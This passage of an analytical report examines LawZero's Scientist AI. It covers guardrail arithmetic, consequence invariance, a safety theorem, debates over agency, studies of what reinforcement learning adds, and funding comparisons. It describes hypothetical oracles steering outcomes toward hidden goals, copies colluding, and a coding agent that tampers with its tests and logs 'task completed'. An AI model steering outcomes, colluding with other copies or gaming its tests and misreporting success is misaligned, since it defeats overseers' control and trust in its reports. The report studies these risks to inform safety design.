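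Part of that argument concerns eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that a network may contain accurate information about something and still output what a person would say about it. In Scientist AI, the hidden statements are in plain language, so users can ask about them directly. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The July paper more cautiously acknowledges that the network could hold information it never puts into words.

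### One action through the guardrail

*AI Safety* (2026), a paper that places Scientist AI within a wider system of checks, mentions an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the guardrail would handle that proposal.

1. The designers have named a harm, H: customers' data leaks within 30 days.
2. Ordinary software, which LawZero calls the scaffold, asks the Predictor for the probability of H if the patch goes ahead. The answer is 2 percent.
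3. It asks for the probability of H if nothing happens. The answer is 0.5 percent.
4. It compares the two as log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The difference is −3.89 − (−5.29) = 1.40.
5. The designers have set the threshold, α, at 0.7, which allows the odds of harm to roughly double. Since 1.40 is higher, the scaffold blocks the patch.

If the agent then writes a better patch and the first estimate falls to 0.6 percent, the difference is 0.18 percentage points and the patch goes through.

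The scaffold applies the same test to the Predictor's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user only gets "noprediction".

The method assumes that doing nothing is safe. If attackers are already using a security hole that the patch would close, blocking the patch could be more dangerous than allowing it. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a different cautious default.

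Small risks can also add up. If 100 patches each raise the odds of a leak by 5 percent, every one passes easily. But if their effects multiply, the odds rise about 130-fold, and a probability of 0.5 percent becomes roughly 40 percent. The July paper acknowledges that a limit on each action doesn't limit the total. It suggests a risk budget covering all the system's actions, but leaves the details to future work.

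### Training without a stake in the future

A forecaster that can influence events can be accurate by making its own predictions come true, so accuracy alone doesn't make it safe. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then throws the game.

Earlier researchers worried that an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions, could make the world easier to predict, in the extreme case by killing everyone. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that they assumed an oracle's training would reward it for good predictions about the future, so it could raise its score this way.

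Under consequence invariance, training scores the Predictor only against a fixed set of records that existed beforehand. Its developers can't reward it for what happens after it releases an answer, or choose between saved versions by seeing which one did better in the world. They may add later observations to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

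The paper also defines consequence invariance mathematically, in terms of swapping the labels of futures that were equally likely beforehand. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same after every such swap, and training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled version the same way.

A simplified version of the paper's example shows the kind of steering this rules out. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of an upward move equals the system's forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A system with the hidden goal of reaching 10 could forecast 75 percent whenever the number was below 10 and 25 percent whenever it was above. Its forecasts would all be accurate, but they would also steer the number toward 10. A consequence-invariant Predictor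 can't do this, because any upward pull at 5 has to come with an equal downward pull at −5, and the steering system pulls upward at both.

The protection is incomplete because the definition allows steering towards 0, which is symmetrical. The real world also has fewer neat mirror images than a number line, and Bengio and colleagues say they haven't analysed how many useful symmetries it has. They add that the property is hard to test from outside, and that the exact relation between the mathematical definition and the plain rule about rewards is still an open question.

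### The safety theorem

Even if nothing rewards steering, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability of that.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, guardrail included, raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers anything. Now sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the Bayesian target. At every step of training:

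probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The proof takes a few lines and only needs C to be finite. What matters is whether C and R are small, and for that Bengio and colleagues offer arguments without a proof:

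- The harm needs many coordinated errors. The theorem is meant for outcomes such as an AI escaping human oversight, which a single bad answer is unlikely to cause. The Predictor would have to underestimate the danger over and over, in a consistent way.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band. There are an enormous number of ways to be slightly wrong, and very few of them line up behind one harmful plan. This would keep R small.
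- Training doesn't seek them out. Under consequence invariance, no signal points towards the dangerous Predictors, so training could only favour them by coincidence. This would keep C small.

The paper illustrates the rarity with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved messages for each user, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

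But a neural network's errors usually aren't independent. A single false generalisation, for example that constant reassurance never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 at once. If 1 percent of the Predictors in some band shared it, R would be at least 1 percent and the theorem would provide little assurance. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the numbers are only illustrative. They also expect a systematic error to conflict with other things the network has learned, which training would penalise. That seems plausible for harms that people have written about at length, but less so for new ones.

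The theorem requires dangerous Predictors to be rare among the random networks that happen to predict as well as the trained one, and R concerns only those networks. Bengio asked 80,000 Hours what evil could come from a randomly initialised network. The answer is very little, because such a network can't do anything, but that doesn't show that R is small. Random networks almost never predict well, so nobody can just collect a sample and count the dangerous ones. According to the paper, neither C nor R is directly computable in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

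Readers who doubt that C is small can use a simpler result that doesn't involve C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, so the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result doesn't cover a Predictor that is still some way from the posterior, as every real one will be.

### What the paper leaves open

Bengio and colleagues are frank about the limits of their case. They don't claim to have established any of the following:

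- **Protection against misuse.** People could use an honest Predictor to do harm on purpose.
- **Protection against honest mistakes.** The theorem doesn't cover scattered errors that come from too little data or computing power.
- **Protection against unknown hazards.** The theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by the truth. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor that misses it still counts as safe.
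- **A definition of harm.** The designers have to choose H, although they can describe it in ordinary language.
- **A finished tagging algorithm.** The paper states what the tagging must achieve and leaves open how to do it.
- **Competitive performance.** The accuracy results hold in the limit of growing data and computing power, and nobody has tested the claim that the Predictor would keep an ordinary model's abilities.
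- **Safety against trick questions.** The authors expect some protection, because an instruction hidden in a document would only enter the system as a record that somebody wrote it.
- **The safety of larger systems.** Agents built on the Predictor, and groups of interacting Predictors, are both out of scope.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, goes further, saying that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This is a reasonable description of the training target, since the same posterior serves both purposes, but it isn't true of the whole system, because a guardrail that withholds an answer makes the system less useful to whoever asked.

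No experiment on a working Scientist AI has yet tested the assumptions. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed three papers and no trained prototype. Two of the papers are about the design, and the third is an experiment on other developers' open-weight models (Llama, Olmo and Qwen). Those models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This result is relevant to whether a model can detect that it is in training, but not to whether Scientist AI works. When Wiblin suggested training a rough early version, Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan.

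### From oracle to agent

The original aim was stricter than the current one. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio described a "completely non-agentic" AI that would have no memory and would only return probabilities. In their February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues recognised that somebody could turn it into an agent by asking what to do to achieve a goal and feeding it the result of each action. But they presented this as something bad actors might do, and called for technical and legal safeguards against it.

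By the spring of 2026, LawZero had made building an agent the next step in its plan after the guardrail. The agent would choose its actions by consulting the Predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his earlier presentations had focused too much on the non-agentic part.

Bengio acknowledges that if one network chooses actions and another acts as a guardrail against harm, the first may find actions that the second wrongly approves. He would train a single network for both jobs at once, so that the part that chooses actions doesn't choose ones for which the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. He says that the same kind of mathematics can give such an agent the same kind of guarantee.

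The July paper doesn't contain that proof. It also warns that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is supposed to remove. For now, the safety case covers a component that has no goals, but Bengio thinks the world wants a product that would have them.

### Does the label "non-agentic" mean anything?

When Bengio's team posted a summary of the 2025 paper on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI safety, several readers doubted that the distinction between predictors and agents would hold. One gave the example of an AI that only labels chess moves by quality. The same network works as a chess-playing agent if someone always plays its top-rated move.

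Another participant, who said that the paper's arguments were Bengio's and not his own, gave the best reply. He argued that an agent's outputs are dangerous because training selected them to bring about an outcome, so they would change if people responded to them differently. He said an oracle's outputs depend only on what is true. Suppose a player always makes the move with the lowest rating. An agent with the goal of making the player win would start giving good moves low ratings, but an honest classifier would keep rating moves as before, and the player would lose.

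This difference is real, and it comes from how developers train the network. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise treat agency as a matter of degree. In their account it consists of intelligence, goals and the range of available actions, and they try to limit the last two. But the reply defends only the classifier. Together, the classifier and the obedient player still form a system that tries to win, and the July paper accepts that a whole system can be agentic even if its Predictor isn't.

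A related worry is that a network trained to predict deceptive people might become deceptive itself. Bengio answers that a psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one. The tagging is meant to have this effect by making the network explain what people write instead of continuing it. Testing whether it does requires a trained system.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some predictions affect what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank has a 90 percent chance of failing, depositors may panic and make the forecast accurate. If it forecasts 5 percent, they stay calm, and that forecast is accurate too.

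The 2025 proposal was to ask the system about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive to steer events through the forecast, but people would use the forecast in the real world, where the system does have influence. A LessWrong commenter added that the method "basically breaks down in the face of collusion", meaning that several copies of the system might coordinate their answers.

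In the 2026 paper, the scaffold instead checks what would happen if the system released a particular number, and searches for one that would remain correct after its release. In the bank example, both 5 and 90 percent qualify, so the scaffold chooses between them using a rule that people have written and can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. If no number qualifies, it can release the one that comes closest.

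This is better because it makes the choice visible. The choice still isn't neutral, since whoever writes the rule decides whether the bank is likely to survive. The approach also depends on the Predictor being right about the effects of unreleased forecasts, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

### Dangerous plans from an honest oracle

An oracle can cause harm without any hidden goal if people follow its recommendations. One LessWrong commenter imagined someone asking an oracle what code to put in a robot and then installing it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a separate post on the forum, predicts that the design will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

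LawZero replies that the Predictor only returns probabilities. Plans come from the Explainer, from an outside agent, or from a person, and the guardrail checks each one before anyone acts on it. For a single plan, this seems like good protection, provided that the Predictor interprets the plan correctly.

A guardrail gives less protection when software searches through many plans for the best one. Suppose the scaffold considers a million plans, of which 1 percent are dangerous, and the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. On average, one dangerous plan gets through. If ignoring safety makes a plan more effective, that plan may well have the highest score, and the scaffold will then choose it. This can happen without any deception and even though the Predictor has no goals.

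As a defence, Bengio proposes that the Predictor estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the scaffold can reject any plan whose risk estimate is too uncertain. This would catch the dangerous plan if the network gave its own answer a low reliability estimate, but not if it were confidently wrong. The July paper argues that confident errors become vanishingly rare with enough training, but it measures this over the questions that users normally ask. A search for the highest-scoring plan can favour the unusual cases where the errors remain.

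## Does giving up agency and reinforcement learning cost capability?

Consequence invariance rules out agentic training, because LawZero can't reward the Predictor for what its answers bring about. Bengio doesn't regard this as a loss. He told 80,000 Hours that he once showed a group of reinforcement learning researchers a slide reading only "Reinforcement learning is evil". But he still has to show that an AI can be any good without it. (ARIA's programme avoids the problem, since the AI behind its verifier can be an ordinary agent.)

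### The argument that agents win

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which only answer questions, which he calls tools, will lose to systems that act. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and shows it to a driver, while an agent would drive the car.

The argument is partly economic. If a person must approve every decision and approval takes half the total time, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen writes that by about 2007, human mistakes were increasingly deciding chess games between human-computer teams.

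He thinks the other part matters more. An agent can choose what to compute, what to learn from and what to try, and these choices make it more intelligent as well as more useful. Suppose a laboratory knows that an alloy melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the melting point to within one degree. If it tests random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it chooses each temperature based on the last result, it can halve the range every time and finish in 10 tests.

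Some skills are almost impossible to learn without such choices. A robot arm that moves at random will practically never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that repeats and adjusts its best attempts can make progress. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it needed to play against itself to get from professional to superhuman level.

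Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This is true, but as he acknowledges, it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile. The proof also compares the best possible systems, so it doesn't show which one a developer with a fixed budget should build.

LawZero can still use much of Branwen's list. A network that concentrates on the relevant part of its input, or computes for longer on a hard question, is making choices in his sense, but developers don't have to reward it for changing the world. They can also select training examples by how much they improve predictions of a fixed dataset. Scientist AI does give up learning by acting on the world and being rewarded for the result.

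A critic on LessWrong argues that a scientist has to be able to intervene in the world. If people who take a certain drug die more often, the drug may be killing them, or sicker people may be more likely to take it. The death rates fit both explanations, so the critic concludes that a system that only observes would have to copy causal claims from humans. This seems too strong, because the observations can include other people's experiments. A randomised trial of the drug is as informative to someone who reads the results as to the doctors who ran it. But a system that only observes would still depend on others to run any new experiment it needed.

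### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Language models learn a great deal in pretraining, which trains them only to predict text. If reinforcement learning adds little more, LawZero loses little capability by avoiding it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, asked whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They compared models' performance in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

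An invented example shows why k matters. A model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60 percent for one and lowers it to zero for the other. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2 to 30 percent. With 128 attempts, the original model has a 1 − 0.98¹²⁸ chance of solving each problem, or about 92 percent, while the retrained model averages at most 50 percent because it never solves the second problem.

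Yue and colleagues found this pattern across their tests. The retrained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more than its retrained version when each had 128 attempts. The original's correct answers weren't just lucky guesses, since the team read its reasoning on 25 problems it rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked answers, did add new abilities.

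Several later studies of mathematical training agree.

- Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the models they started from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the retrained models solved, 3.5 percent held up on a second look.
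- Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose score on 120 competition problems had risen from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They let the original write the answers, but used the retrained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the original begin every answer with "Alright" recovered 35 percent.
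- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Much longer training did produce a modest real improvement.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached the opposite conclusion. They taught a model some functions that change a string of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combine them. For example, if one function reverses a word and another moves each letter forward by one, "cat" becomes "tac" and then "ubd". The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including longer ones than it had practised. In a post about the work, they argue that the pessimistic results come from tasks that the models already did well on before reinforcement learning.

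Training the model to predict the next token on the same data didn't teach it to combine functions. This is bad news for LawZero, because Bengio describes Scientist AI's training as much closer to pretraining than to reinforcement learning.

Other experiments suggest that combining skills depends more on supervised examples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's ability to chain calculations only if earlier supervised training had included some chains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored below 3 percent on chains of four string functions. Training on supervised examples raised the score to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 percent.

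Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why it struggles from a standing start. In a common method, the model attempts a problem several times, and training strengthens each attempt according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt in eight gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues added 20 worked solutions from a stronger model in each of three rounds. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

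Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) largely reconcile these findings in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They controlled all the training data for their small models, starting with arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. More practice on such problems made the models more reliable, but didn't increase the number they could solve when given 128 attempts at each. Practice on problems of 11 to 14 steps added new ability, because the models could already solve a few of them. The models gained little from practice on problems that were far too hard for them.

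The evidence on agents is thinner. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a model with a search tool on 100 questions like "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", where the second search depends on the first. The original model solved 77 questions at least once in 64 attempts on each. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 81, and one trained to imitate expert records of the same training problems solved 73. The reinforcement learning version solved five questions that the original missed and missed one that the original solved, a difference that could easily be luck. It also solved nine questions that the imitation version missed and missed one that the imitation version solved, which is harder to attribute to luck.

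Most of these studies suggest that a predictor could have much of an ordinary model's knowledge without reinforcement learning. But customers pay for reliability, which reinforcement learning improves. In the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the original model solved 30 percent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the retrained model solved an average of 19.3 percent in a single attempt. A predictor that always recognised the right answer could therefore do at least as well as a single attempt by the retrained model, but it would have to write and check 16 answers. With 16 attempts and the same ability to recognise right answers, the retrained model would solve 40 percent.

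These percentages may not hold for frontier models, because the largest model in the studies by Yue and Yang has 32 billion parameters and only Zhai and colleagues tested an agent. Reinforcement learning seems most likely to add new abilities through long training on hard tasks, which frontier companies can best afford.

### Ranking experiments by information gain

Bengio's answer to the argument about experiments is that a good predictor can also work out which experiment would be most informative. The standard measure is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty:

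gain = H(before) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

The sum covers all possible results. If there are two possible causes and one has probability p, the uncertainty in bits is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is 1 when both causes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

Suppose a town has found lead in its tap water, and the Predictor gives equal probabilities to a factory upstream and old pipes as the source. The town can afford one more test.

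1. **Test the water before it enters the pipes.** The Predictor expects a high reading with probability 90 percent if the factory is to blame and 10 percent if the pipes are. Either result makes one cause 90 percent likely and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.53 bits.
2. **Test another kitchen tap.** The probabilities of a high reading are 60 percent for the factory and 50 percent for the pipes. Neither result would change the picture much, and the gain is only about 0.007 bits.

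The ranking requires asking the Predictor five questions, which it can answer without preferring any outcome. The scaffold can also ask it whether either test would hurt anyone.

This is a good answer to the claim that only an agent can tell which experiment is worth doing. It doesn't replace an agent that runs thousands of small experiments, like the robot arm learning to grip. The scaffold can add each new result to the Predictor's context, but the network learns from those results only when developers retrain or fine-tune it. If the system ran its own tests automatically, it would be an agent, and the safety theorem doesn't cover agents.

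The calculation also covers only the explanations somebody has thought of. If the lead comes from the solder in water meters, a test that would reveal this gets no credit until the Explainer or a person suggests solder as the source.

### Learning from what other agents did

Rob Wiblin asked Bengio whether Scientist AI might know a lot and still be hopeless at practical work. He pointed out that very knowledgeable models had struggled to navigate a web page a year or two earlier. Bengio replied that developers could train Scientist AI on records of what any agent did, what it observed and what happened next.

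Unlike a plain imitator, which learns what an expert would do, the Predictor would learn what each action leads to. It could therefore learn what to avoid from records of mistakes that would make an imitator worse. By comparing predicted consequences, an agent built on the Predictor could in principle do better than anyone in the records.

This approach is known to be weak in situations that the records don't cover. Branwen points out that experts avoid the stupidest and most catastrophic mistakes, so their records contain little about how to recognize those mistakes or recover from them. Small errors then become serious. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance at each step of ending up somewhere unfamiliar, and can't find its way back. It completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If it also learns from the records how to recover nine times out of ten, its chance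 of getting permanently lost falls to 0.1 percent per step, and it completes about 90 percent of such tasks.

The natural remedy is to let the system act, record its mistakes and train it on those records. Consequence invariance allows this if the records only enter a later training run, but each round then requires more training. Bengio hopes to borrow from companies' work on continual learning, which aims to let a model keep learning after its release.

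In the meantime, the Predictor could flag its estimates as unreliable in unfamiliar situations. That is better than giving wrong estimates with high confidence, but an agent that stops at every flag won't finish many difficult jobs.

Zhai and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about relying on records. Their imitating model solved three two-search questions that the original could not, but failed seven that the original could solve. The test was harsh, though, because it used only 200 records, which were built from the answer key and included no failed searches. The distillation results are more encouraging, and suggest that a model learns most from records produced by a system better than itself.

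That makes frontier agents the obvious source, but training on their logs might pass on their habits. If models can pick up a drive for self-preservation from human writing, an ordinary model trained to continue a deceptive agent's logs could presumably pick up deception the same way. Scientist AI's tagging is supposed to prevent this by turning each log into evidence about what a particular agent did.

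The tags may not be enough if the logs are wrong about which tasks succeeded. Suppose a coding agent made a faulty program pass its tests by tampering with them, and the log says "task completed". The Predictor could learn that tampering is a good way to complete tasks, even if it has no goal of deceiving anyone. Asking whether the program will work, and not just whether it will pass its tests, helps only if the records show which programs worked. The recorded agents' habits could also return if developers train a component to propose the actions those agents would have taken. Nobody has tested either possibility.

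### Could the safer design be more capable?

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he expects Scientist AI to be better than frontier models given the same data and computing power, partly because it would look for causes. The mechanisms behind surface patterns usually stay the same when the patterns change. For example, a system that has learned only that umbrellas appear before the streets get wet will wrongly predict wet streets when a shop gives away free umbrellas, while one that has learned that rain explains both will not.

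A model that knows the causes plausibly copes better with new situations, but LawZero's training may not find more of them than ordinary pretraining does. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that training will favor factual, causal explanations because they account for the data more compactly, and they say this needs empirical validation. Bengio also agreed with Wiblin that current models probably represent the truth internally, because doing so improves their predictions. If so, ordinary models already get part of the benefit, and Scientist AI's advantage is limited to what its training adds.

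He also expects structured reasoning to be an advantage. A current model can write a persuasive chain of thought that doesn't support its answer. Scientist AI's hidden statements, each with its own probability, are meant to work more like the steps of a mathematical proof.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers made their models more accurate and reduced cheating. But they had generated the problems themselves and knew every correct step. In politics or medicine, the Predictor would mostly have to check statements against its other beliefs, which can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

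Wiblin had a simpler reason to doubt the claim. If the approach produced more capable models, companies would presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too busy competing to consider a different approach. The companies' lack of interest and Bengio's untested theory are both weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

### What an agent would cost to run

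The simplest way to build an agent from the Predictor is to query it about every available action. Suppose there are k actions at each of T steps. For each action, the scaffold makes one call to estimate the probability that it achieves the user's goal and another to estimate the probability that it causes harm. It makes one more call per step to estimate the probability of harm if the agent does nothing. The total is T × (2k + 1) calls, or 2,050 for 20 actions and 50 steps.

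With a learned policy, a trained component that proposes an action directly, far fewer calls are needed. Each step then takes one call for the proposal and two for the guardrail, which comes to 150 calls across all steps. If the guardrail rejects one proposal in ten, the average total rises to about 161. The table leaves out rejections and is based on the assumption that the ordinary agent proposes an action in one call.

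| Design | Calls per step | Calls for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without a guardrail | 1 | 50 |
| Ordinary agent with a Scientist AI guardrail | 3 | 150 |
| Predictor with a learned policy | 3 | 150 |
| Predictor that scores 20 actions | 41 | 2,050 |

More careful reasoning requires more calls. If the Explainer proposes one hidden statement for each question, the scaffold needs one call for the proposal and three for the probabilities, which raises the total from 2,050 calls to 8,200.

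Making 41 times as many calls need not cost 41 times as much. A call that returns a single number takes less computation than one that writes a page of code, and a computer can process the shared context once and score the actions in parallel.

The scaffold also can't score every complete plan, because 20 choices at each of 50 steps give about 10⁶⁵ of them. It can instead query the Predictor about whether an action will lead to the goal, but the answer depends on the agent's later actions, which the Predictor must also predict.

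For most office work, nobody can list all the possible actions. The next action may be an email or a new piece of software, and something has to write the candidates before the Predictor can compare them. A competitive agent would therefore almost certainly need a learned policy. One way to train this policy without reinforcement learning would be to teach it to propose whatever the slow method would have chosen. The policy would inherit the Predictor's mistakes about which actions work, while an ordinary agent can correct such mistakes by trying the actions in training. Giving up reinforcement learning would probably reduce capability the most here.

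### What nobody has measured

There is no published comparison between a Scientist AI and an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. Several narrower measurements are missing too:

- how much knowledge a network gains or loses when its training text arrives as tagged statements
- how often the Predictor can pick out the right answer from many attempts, especially where no program can check it
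- how reliably an agent with a learned policy completes tasks of several hours, and how often its guardrail stops it for no good reason
- how many rounds of recording and retraining it takes to match an agent that practised with reinforcement learning
- whether an agent that learns from frontier agents' records also learns to cheat

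## How large is the funding gap, and what can the available money buy?

All of these measurements require somebody to train a Scientist AI, and LawZero's budget limits how large that system can be.

### The money on each side

LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists by the time Bengio spoke to 80,000 Hours in the spring of 2026. Most of it seems to have come early, since *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) mentions a reported US$30 million from the first donors, followed by a major grant from the Gates Foundation. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, but did not give their value. The September commitment from Canada and Germany is about six times the total of all earlier cash donations.

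Some accounts overstate that commitment. The German press release from LawZero (2026) gives 300 million US dollars in its headline but 300 million Canadian dollars in its text. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, also reports the amount in Canadian dollars, so the commitment is worth about US$215 million.

Germany will pay half, or €100 million, to support research at LawZero's new German site, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. A Polish report, TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, puts Canada's share at C$150 million and converts Germany's to more than C$160 million. Together these slightly exceed the announced maximum of C$300 million, probably because the German share is rounded. None of these accounts includes the number of years the funding will cover.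 The full amount would provide C$100 million a year for three years, but only C$50 million a year for six. LawZero announced "up to" this amount, so the final sum may be smaller.

Ammann's programme at ARIA has £59 million for about three and a half years, or roughly £17 million a year. The £59 million includes £18 million that ARIA had set aside for the specialised AI it no longer plans to fund.

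Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026 and still made an operating loss, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). It disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in its securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) gives the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which total up to $740 billion.

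Frontier companies rarely publish what a single training run costs, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about $490 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that growth continued after Grok 4, a frontier run in late 2026 would cost about $1.6 billion, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

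The table converts currencies at US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar and US$1.33 to the pound.

| Date | Recipient or spender | What the money is | Amount in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 to late 2027 | ARIA | Budget for Safeguarded AI | 78 million |
| By April 2026 | LawZero | Donations | 35 million |
| July 2026 | LawZero | Computing resources from Nvidia | Not announced |
| September 2026 | LawZero | Commitment from Canada and Germany | Up to 215 million |
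| 2025 | xAI | Training Grok 4 | 490 million (estimate) |
| Late 2026 | A frontier company | One training run | 1.6 billion (extrapolation) |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | Revenue | 17 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Future spending commitments | 895 billion |
| All of 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Planned capital spending | Up to 740 billion |

Anthropic takes in as much revenue in about 28 hours as the two governments have promised LawZero. This comparison overstates the gap, because Anthropic spends most of its revenue on things LawZero doesn't do, such as running models for customers. The four large companies' capital spending is about 3,400 times the governments' commitment, but that comparison is even less informative, because their data centers also support search engines, online shops and other companies' software, and will do so for years.

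Comparing the governments' commitment with the cost of one training run, by contrast, understates the gap. A $1.6 billion run costs only about seven times the commitment, but a company also has to pay for the experiments that come before it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of the models it released.

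Annual research spending seems the fairest basis for comparison. If LawZero spreads the US$215 million over four years, it has about $54 million a year for everything, including salaries. OpenAI spent over 90 times as much on research computing alone in 2024, and the ratio has probably grown since.

### How much computing power that buys

A common rule converts the size of a model into the computing power needed to train it:

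operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. (Some large models use only part of the network for each token, in which case only the active parameters count.)

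Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, and then compare each one with an ordinary open-weight model of the same size that had used the same data. Suppose the model has 7 billion parameters and trains on 6 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations

A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers use perhaps 40 percent of that. If such a chip rents for $2 an hour, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. At that price, the small model costs about $350,000.

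Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times as many. That total includes reinforcement learning, which the simple rule doesn't describe well, but the difference is too large for this to matter much.

LawZero has to pay staff as well as buy chips. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that it had roughly 40 staff in July and hoped to have 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually. If it averages 150 people over four years, at $250,000 each a year including overheads, staff will cost $150 million, leaving $65 million of the governments' money for computing.

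| Training run | Operations | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | $350,000 |
| Everything LawZero could spend on computing after salaries | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | $65 million |
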